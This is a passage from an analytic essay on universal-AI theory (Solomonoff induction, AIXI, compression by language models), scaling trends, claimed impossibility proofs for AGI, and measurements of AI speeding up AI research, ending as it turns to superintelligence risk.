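The figures also leave out the size of the compressor. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a recipient without the model would need more than 140 gigabytes of data to recover one gigabyte of text. The model saves about 0.4 gigabytes more than gzip on each gigabyte of text, so the weights and compressed text together would be smaller than gzip's output only after about 350 gigabytes of text.

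*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) looked for models small enough to compress data competitively when their weights count towards the compressed size. The team trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture of these. According to the compression review by Genewein and colleagues, models with up to 20 million weights could beat the standard tools, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to appear between 20 million and a billion weights, although the two groups also used different training data.

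The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program, and the text to be compressed is only a gigabyte, so the rules favor small models. Someone trying to win would have had no reason to build a network with billions of weights, even though such networks turned out to have more of the general ability that Hutter wanted to encourage.

### Networks as approximate universal predictors

A more recent argument is that training on varied data pushes a network towards Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method that AIXI depends on.

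Suppose half the sequences in a training set come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. All of the first coin's sequences begin with three heads, as do one in eight of the fair coin's. A sequence that begins with three heads therefore has a 1/9 chance of coming from the fair coin, and its next toss has a 17/18 chance of being heads. A network that minimizes its log-loss must assign heads a probability of 17/18 after three heads, and 1/2 once a tail has appeared. These probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed the rule into the network. The network's weights are fixed after training, but it can still infer which coin produced a sequence from the tosses in its input.

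The same holds for any mixture of sources if the network is large enough and its training succeeds completely. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, with shorter programs more common, Solomonoff's predictor is the best possible one for the mixture.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this on a small scale. They used five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, each in three sizes. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, from one of three sources.

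The first source produced bits whose probabilities depended on the preceding bits. These are the patterns that the prediction trees in MC-AIXI-CTW can represent, so context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions and provides an exact standard. The largest transformer matched it almost perfectly within the range of its training, and the largest LSTM came close. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed badly. The LSTMs did better, and context tree weighting works at any length. The transformer had not learned the method in a form that worked on longer sequences.

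The second source was 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest transformer did best here too, and again did poorly on longer sequences.

For the third source, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a seven-instruction language and ran each one for up to 1,000 steps. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions for such data, so the researchers used each program's length as a rough standard. If a 50-bit program printed a sequence, the ideal predictor needs at most about 50 bits to encode it. All the networks did better than this standard on average, without access to the programs. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, which suggests that they had learned some reusable patterns from the random programs.

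Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many useful programs by choosing instructions according to a simple statistical pattern. They also proved that changing the probabilities of programs in this way still gives a universal predictor, as long as every program has some chance of being drawn.

In their review, Genewein and colleagues use this theorem to connect the small experiments with large language models. They suggest treating internet text, which includes code, mathematics, stories and arguments produced by a great variety of processes, as a very uneven sample of the outputs of all programs. Training on it would then lead towards a universal predictor that is especially good at predicting the things people care about.

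This is the weakest step in the argument. The theorem requires every program to have some chance of appearing, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that human data, including internet text, do not cover the outputs of all programs. They also acknowledge that transformers, which can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, are not universal. They expect larger networks and more varied data to narrow the gap between real models and the ideal, but never to close it.

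The review also describes direct evidence of the gap, from tests by Falck and colleagues. If a Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 70%, it cannot expect that figure to drift up or down before it receives new data. Leading language models systematically broke this rule in the tests.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much such imperfections can matter. Suppose a network's total log-loss is 0.01 bits worse than the ideal predictor's. Averaged over all tasks, weighted by their share of the training data, the extra error in its predictions is also on the order of 0.01. But on a task that makes up one-millionth of the data, the extra error can be on the order of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. This happens if the task always starts with an opening that is very rare overall, and the network guesses at random for thousands of steps after that opening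 but predicts well everywhere else, so the failure barely affects the average.

Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models with excellent test scores can do badly in unusual situations. It also gives engineers a reason to add artificial examples of rare but important tasks. If the task in the example made up one-thousandth of the data, the extra error could be only on the order of 10.

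Not everyone accepts the comparison with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine also applies here, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title. The experiments with exact standards show that ordinary training can produce Bayesian predictions without anyone designing them, but they give much less support to the claim that a language model is close to universal.

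### Moving planning into the predictor

AIXI has an exhaustive planner as well as a predictor, while a language model only predicts. If planning always required a separate search, the formalists' account of language models would be incomplete.

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues described an agent called Self-AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. A chess player who knows how she usually plays can estimate where each possible move will lead without examining every line. If she always chooses the move with the best estimate, her play improves, and so do her predictions of it, which makes her next estimates better. Catt and colleagues proved that, under some strong assumptions, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's results and the best possible results approaches zero over time.

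*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removed those assumptions and also the need to predict the world. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps after each possible action. Suppose it expects pressing the left button to lead to a reward of either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances, and pressing the right button to lead to 0.5. The average for the left button is 0.4, so it prefers the right button. It also acts at random some of the time. If it does so in 10% of steps, it will press right 95% of the time and left 5%.

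The agent can learn from its predictions only after a delay, because a total over the next five steps is unknown until those steps have passed. AIQI therefore records totals at least five steps apart and predicts the next total from the earlier ones.

Kim and Lee proved that, with a suitable setup, AIQI's results eventually stay within any chosen margin of the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee for small margins, because it never acts at random and so may never discover something valuable. The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true one, which depends on the agent's own behavior. Kim and Lee met this condition with a reflective oracle, as Meulemans and colleagues did, so the ideal version of AIQI is no more practical than AIXI.

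Chess provides evidence from real networks. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on 530 million positions from 10 million games, with each position evaluated by the chess program Stockfish. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, chose moves without searching ahead and was rated 2299 in a tournament among programs. In comparison, DeepMind's AlphaZero was rated 1992 at best without search and 2470 with 400 simulations per move, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with 0.05 seconds per move. Most of the positions the network faced were new to it, so it could not simply have memorized the answers.

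The network had learned much of Stockfish's planning, though not all of it. The approach still relied on search, but Stockfish had already done it to produce the training data, so the computation for planning moved from play to training.

A model that learns from other people's actions can also mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose doctors prescribe a certain drug only after a positive test. A model trained on their records may prescribe the drug itself and then treat that prescription as evidence that the test was positive. Genewein and colleagues explain in their compression review that an agent has to treat its actions as choices, from which it learns nothing about what came before. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on the results of the models' own actions, which helps correct the problem, but Genewein and colleagues call a principled solution that works at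 scale an open challenge.

Engineers began using agents without a model of the world in the 1980s, and DeepMind's Atari program was a later example. More than a decade after that program succeeded, Kim and Lee proved that such an agent could be nearly optimal in the formalists' very general setting.

### Scale, experiment and "The Bitter Lesson"

The people who built the large models relied mainly on experiments. They found that log-loss falls in a regular way as they add weights, data and computation. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, describes the pattern as an approximate power law. For example, if the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%. Such "scaling laws" let a company estimate from small, cheap runs what a very expensive one would achieve.

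Scaling laws also helped engineers design models. For a fixed amount of computation, engineers can train a larger network on less data or a smaller one on more. DeepMind measured this trade-off and used the results to choose Chinchilla's size and amount of training data. Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little data.

Researchers found these laws by training many networks and fitting curves to the results. They did not derive them from Solomonoff's theory, and they had no design for a whole mind. The curves describe log-loss, so a formalist could call them laws about compression, but Claude Shannon deserves at least as much credit for log-loss as the formalists do. He connected probability with code length in 1948, and a few years later he estimated how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a text.

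Richard Sutton, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that throughout the history of AI, general methods that could use ever more computation had won in the end. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, he wrote, and this helped at first but later held them back. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seemed able to improve without limit as computers got faster.

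The criticism in Sutton's essay applies most strongly to the scruffy programs of the 1970s, with their hand-written scripts about restaurants. It also applies to parts of later cognitive architectures, such as OpenCog's internal economy of attention, because Sutton thought designers should not build in their own ideas of how minds work. It applies less to NARS, which starts with little knowledge of the world, although its rules are still based on Wang's theory of reasoning.

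AIXI looks like an extreme version of what Sutton recommended, since it consists of learning and search and its only built-in bias is toward short programs. But AIXItl, its computable variant, is nearly as general and still far too slow to use. Besides being general, a method must turn extra computation into better results at a practical rate, and AIXI's equation does not show which methods do this.

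Researchers tried the transformer and found that it worked. It is still unclear which parts of its design mattered. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open how much of the architecture is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

This way of working resembles the builders' method of running a system and revising it. According to *From AGI to ASI*, most of the gains in training efficiency have come from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But Goertzel designed ways for reasoning, memory and attention to work together, whereas the teams behind the large models mostly improved the network, the data and the training process, and relied on training to organize the network's internal workings.

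### Explaining a success and causing it

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to show how much models could improve with scale. Delétang's compression tests, Self-AIXI, the networks trained on random programs and AIQI all appeared between 2023 and 2026. This research may explain why large models work, but it came too late to have led to the earlier ones.

The older theory could have influenced today's large models, since Solomonoff's work dates from 1964 and Hutter's from around 2000. The best evidence against a large influence is that *From AGI to ASI* concedes the theory is arguably not the main force behind modern AI. Legg and Hutter co-wrote that paper, and few people have more reason to credit it. The theory may still have had a smaller effect, perhaps through the people and ambitions that formalists brought to DeepMind.

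Hand-designed cognitive architectures have no better claim than formal theories to have led to today's large models. None of the leading language models grew out of NARS or OpenCog. Language models have lately influenced this work instead, as Goertzel has made room in Hyperon for them to supply knowledge. Builders can point out that companies now combine language models with memory, tools and planning software, and that this resembles the integrated system they always said was necessary. Formalists can similarly point out that adding planning to a predictor resembles AIXI, which combines the two. Both descriptions fit, but that is not evidence that the designers of modern systems got the idea from either school.

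The theory would have a stronger claim if it led engineers to do something useful that they would not have tried otherwise. Training on random programs is a good candidate, because there is little reason to expect it to help without Solomonoff's theory. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed mixing such data with existing datasets to improve future models. Their tests used much smaller networks and training sequences of at most 256 symbols, so they don't show whether the same data would help a large language model.

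## How capable a superintelligence could be: bounds and trends

The theory of AIXI may have had little influence on how engineers built large models, but researchers can use it to study how capable later systems might become. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, uses the formalists' theorems about the limits of any machine to set upper bounds on artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also extrapolates upward from trends in today's systems, which come from running and measuring those systems, as the builders recommended.

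### Better than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models already are. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not qualify because each surpasses people in only one domain.

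To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI should reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to beat their result within about a year. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this restriction, the experts could build an ASI themselves and let it solve the problem, so no machine could count as better than people.

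The Legg–Hutter measure suggests a single scale, with human-level AGI partway up, ASI well above it and AIXI at the top. Since AIXI is incomputable, real systems can approach it but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues do not try to calculate any scores. They also expect real abilities to be uneven, so a system could be far above human level at mathematics and below it at something else. Choosing a different universal machine may also change which of two systems ranks higher, a problem that Leike and Hutter found.

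Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that progress would stop near human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Their main reason is that programs have advantages over human experts that grow with computing power. A company can copy a trained program along with everything it has learned, run a million copies, and combine what they learn. It can also run the program faster or move it to a better computer. But fast communication could be a disadvantage. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, so a machine that exchanges data quickly might never need such abstractions or develop them.

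### What physics and logic rule out

AIXI sets a limit on learning, because on average no agent can make better use of its experience. Other limits come from outside the theory:

| Source of the limit | What it restricts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals and the energy cost of computing | A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface |
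| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how quickly | A complete design for a factory is not yet a factory |
| Observation | Prediction and control from imprecise measurements | Small errors in today's weather data spoil a forecast for next month |
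| Complexity theory | Problems whose cost grows too fast | Checking every route through 20 cities means comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them |
| Logic | Questions that no program can always answer | Whether an arbitrary program will ever halt |

These limits can determine whether a specified method is feasible. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A machine that uses a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Suppose it runs AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, and every step erases one bit. If AIXItl considers programs of up to 100 bits and runs each for 1,000 steps, choosing one action takes about an hour. With programs of up to 200 bits, it takes more than 10²⁶ years.

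The calculation rules out one algorithm, but another might do the same job with far less computation. Genewein and colleagues admit that the limits in their list "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of preindustrial times. A study that follows mice for their whole lives takes about three years, and no amount of intelligence will shorten it. But nobody knows how many such studies a treatment for ageing would require, or how many a good enough simulation could replace.

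Complexity theory has a similar gap because many of its bounds describe the worst case. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route through every set of cities, but programs routinely find excellent routes through thousands of cities.

Most of these limits also apply to people. No human can solve the halting problem or send a message faster than light. A machine could be far more capable than any human organization without coming close to any limit in the table.

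Genewein and colleagues also use theory to ask whether current AI methods could lead to superintelligence. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle if training on varied data moves a network towards universal prediction and engineers add planning. They say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive, and that current models still struggle to learn continuously, handle very long tasks and plan robustly.

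### A proof that AGI is out of reach

Other theorists have claimed a much lower limit on what AI can achieve. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told ScienceBlog that pursuing AGI is a "fool's errand".

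A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

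Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B_s* contains those that would be suitably human-like in *s*. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose five of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, so random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the required margin is 1/*n*, the program has to succeed only 5.1% of the time. Nobody would mistake such a program for a person, so a proof that even this is intractable would be a very strong result.

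The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which starts with a source of inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either some short, fast program always gives the right answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara for the claim that this is intractable.

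Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's inputs and answers as situations and behaviors, then test the resulting program on 1,000 new inputs. Coin flips would give the right answer about 500 times, give or take 16. If the program is right 600 times, there is almost certainly a pattern, and if it stays close to 500, there probably isn't one. The learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since no fast method can do that, Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

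### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the step from human behavior to the puzzle. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behavior, but the proof gives that method examples from any source, as long as a computer can generate them efficiently. A method could learn human behavior well but fail on the puzzle, and the argument would not apply to it. The proof uses the same symbol for both kinds of data, which makes the switch easy to miss.

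In an appendix, van Rooij and colleagues do require the learning method to work whatever the source of the data. The proof can then succeed, but it applies to a machine that can learn any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no such machine is likely to exist. Suppose, for example, that each answer is one bit of an encrypted message. Someone with the key can write a short, fast program that is always right, but if the encryption is good, nobody can find that program by studying examples. Human behavior has much more structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly follow its grammar.

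Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already do. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so one could replace "human behavior" throughout with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same argument would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even apply to sorting images into bright and dark ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixels.

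The underlying error is to infer that a particular case is hard because the hardest cases are hard. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfiability, the problem of finding values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The general problem is intractable as far as anyone knows, but it becomes easy if each condition mentions only two variables. Suppose that Anna or Ben must attend a meeting, and that Ben attends only if Carl does. If Anna stays home, Ben must attend, and so must Carl. A program can follow such chains of consequences quickly, even for large numbers of people.

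Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier for Dr. Ingenia in some respects, but they also made it harder by requiring the method to handle data that no human would produce. They could argue that a problem that is intractable under ideal conditions must be at least as hard in reality. But without a proof that the added difficulty never outweighs the advantages they gave Dr. Ingenia, their result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

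One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behavior that really is unlearnable. A candidate is carrying out an encryption algorithm with pencil and paper. But the algorithm may become much easier to learn if the examples include the person's working. If they leave out the working and the key, the task is hopeless but also unnatural. A learner might also find code for the algorithm elsewhere in its data. Guerzhoy therefore asks for two things that nobody has provided: a precise mathematical description of human behavior, and an account of learning methods whose built-in biases suit it.

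Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site, described the theorem more cautiously, as applying "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because every practical learning method makes assumptions. The theorem supports the conclusion, which Sterkenburg and Legg reached in other ways, that no computable method learns everything. It gives no particular reason to think that machines cannot learn human abilities.

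Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like behavior, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn such behavior would not rule out superintelligence, because a machine might surpass people without learning from examples of what they do. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself.

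In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts the claimed limits of language models into five kinds. Critics may hold that human-level language is incomputable, intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the networks can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many objections are claims about learning. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models need an internal model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the question is whether it would learn one from text.

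Guerzhoy adds that arguments from intractability usually rely on P ≠ NP, the unproven but widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He argues that this is hard to reconcile with the view that people are products of an ordinary physical process, because if producing creatures with language is intractable, either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is too quick, because intractability concerns how the resources needed grow as a problem gets larger, and evolution solved one problem of a fixed size using a whole planet for billions of years. Our existence shows that human intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can reproduce it with practical resources.

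### Hallucination and self-prediction

Two impossibility theorems from 2025 are more modest, and both depend heavily on their assumptions. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model as a collection of components that each know something and compete to shape the answer. He proves that when all of them contest a fact they have in common, no way of combining them can always have four desirable properties:

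- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It adds no confidence beyond what they supplied.
- It gives every relevant component a reason to contribute.
- It produces the best answer that their knowledge allows.

One version of the theorem uses the fact that the log-loss of an averaged forecast is never higher than the average log-loss of the individual forecasts. Suppose two components give the word that comes next probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their log-losses are about 0.32 and 2.32 bits, which average 1.32. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the word a probability of 0.5, for a log-loss of 1 bit. This is 0.32 bits lower than the components' average, and Karpowicz counts such a difference as confidence that no component supplied. If both components had given the word a probability of 0.5, the difference would have been zero.

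"Hallucination" in this theorem therefore means excess confidence, as measured by a particular method of accounting. Karpowicz says explicitly that an answer with excess confidence may be correct. The obstacle disappears in some cases, such as when the components agree. The theorem gives designers a reason to have a system check its answers against outside evidence, but it does not show how often a future system must be wrong.

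Karpowicz contrasts his result with a statistical one by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. As he summarizes it, a model whose stated probabilities are accurate must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the minimum rate is also 20%. This is more informative than a bare impossibility result because engineers can see from it what to change. He also cites Suzuki and colleagues, who found that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

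Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers how well an agent can predict its own limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If λ is the rate of growth, ε the initial error, δ the largest error one can tolerate and *C* a constant, predictions remain useful for a time

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ / (C·ε))

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when they reach 1,000 times their initial size. The forecast would then last about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it by only about 40 days. A superintelligence with far better instruments would still face this limit, although it might achieve its aims by intervening repeatedly instead of predicting everything in advance.

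Ganguly argues that an agent cannot compute this horizon for itself in every chaotic environment, because that would require solving problems like the halting problem. He only sketches a proof, and the claim is about arbitrary environments. In a familiar environment, the formula already gives an estimate, and weather forecasters can measure how long their predictions stay accurate by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. If human reasoning is computable, the result also applies to people, so it doesn't limit how far a machine could surpass them.

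### Extending the growth of computing power

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate toward superintelligence from three trends of the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute 10-billion-fold.

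Such products are very sensitive to each factor. If investment grew by only 20% a year, effective compute would grow 5.4-fold annually and about 20-million-fold over ten years, which is 500 times less than the earlier estimate.

Genewein and colleagues also consider what happens if investment slows but costs continue to fall. They assume that the cost of a fixed AI workload drops fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the likely result "cognitive industrialization", in which work that today's best systems can do only at great expense becomes a cheap commodity. This would transform much of the economy even if no machine became smarter than today's best.

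It is much less certain that more computing also produces smarter machines. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold annual increase in compute yields only one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it too grows tenfold a year. AI systems that speed up AI research could make growth faster still. Suppose ability takes 12 months to double, then six, then three, and the time keeps halving. The doubling times add up to 24 months, so ability would in theory become infinite within two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural systems, shortages and other frictions slow such growth long before that point. Nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

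### How long a task can a model complete?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

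In May, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes almost all the longest tasks in a collection, researchers cannot find the length at which it would start to fail. The 16-hour limit therefore comes from the test and is not evidence of a limit on the models' abilities.

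Working 2,000 hours a year each, the 20,000 experts would put in about 400 million hours over ten years. Reaching that total from 16 hours would take between 24 and 25 doublings. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. If the trend continued at four months per doubling, a model would reach 400 million hours in about eight years. At seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 14 years.

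This calculation has serious flaws. METR has never measured a task anywhere near that size, and a problem that occupies a whole research field differs from a very long programming job. Succeeding half the time is also far short of the reliable superiority that Genewein and colleagues require. The calculation mainly shows how an ordinary disagreement about the recent trend changes the forecast by six years.

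### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

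In November, METR published a more independent study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

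The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants.

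Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with 1.9. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. The employees may also have been far too optimistic. Their estimate comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in an earlier risk report. METR thought that survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's past research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

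The benchmark result is stronger evidence, but it also depends on the choice of method and models. Lorica reports that different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier research may be slower. Unreleased models also make a large difference. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

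Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

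In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for forecasts, but it is also the hardest to assess because the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also said that the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

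thezvi writes that the results are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence is too limited to support that extrapolation, since it covers about one year at one company, during which people still directed the research. But it counts against forecasters who expected almost no effect. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

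### Dates without a ceiling

A trend relates ability to time, so anyone can extend it to the date on which it reaches a chosen level. It cannot reveal where the growth will end, because growth towards a low ceiling and growth towards a high one look almost the same at the beginning. Suppose that two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year, but follow S-shaped curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000:

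| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 |

After five years they differ by 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the measurements of AI progress. By year 15, one is more than 30 times the other.

The theorems have the opposite limitation, since they give no dates. The proof that no agent scores higher than AIXI and Legg's proofs about general predictors hold for every machine, no matter when it is built. To get a date from them, one would need to know how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces and how quickly the amount of computing will grow. The trends give a rough estimate of that growth, but neither approach provides a reliable estimate of how much intelligence the computing would produce.

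That rate may also depend on how researchers get from AGI to ASI. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, which could all be under way at once:

- **Scaling:** companies continue to increase computing, model size and data. They may run short of high-quality text later this decade, and it is unclear how well data generated by models can replace it.
- **A new paradigm:** researchers find methods very different from today's large networks, which makes both the timing and the obstacles hard to predict.
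- **Groups of agents:** many AGIs together achieve what none could alone. Running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, and researchers understand little about how such groups would organize themselves.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI systems speed up AI research, including the work of improving themselves. Progress might explode or soon taper off.

According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling is the only pathway with enough history to fit a forecasting model. METR's study provides some early data on recursive improvement, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a small, measurable example. Forecasters have no comparable data for a new paradigm. To make forecasts about groups of agents, they would need to know whether a million copies of an AGI would work together like a well-run research field or mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

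## How dangerous a superintelligence could be: theorems and experience

Researchers cannot infer what a superintelligence would do just from how capable it could be. Some formalists think they can work out part of its behavior in advance by studying how an ideal agent would behave. Goertzel expects to learn how it would behave by building early systems and watching how their values develop. Results about an ideal agent may describe a danger that no real system poses, but researchers who wait for experience may discover a real danger too late.

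### Studying machines that nobody can run

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, an AGI safety nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His defense of the formalist method, *Unbounded analysis*, is about programs that would need an impossible amount of computing power, beginning with chess.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued correctly that a person was hiding inside it, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by exhaustive search. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for Deep Blue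 to defeat Kasparov, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what kind of work a chess program had to do.

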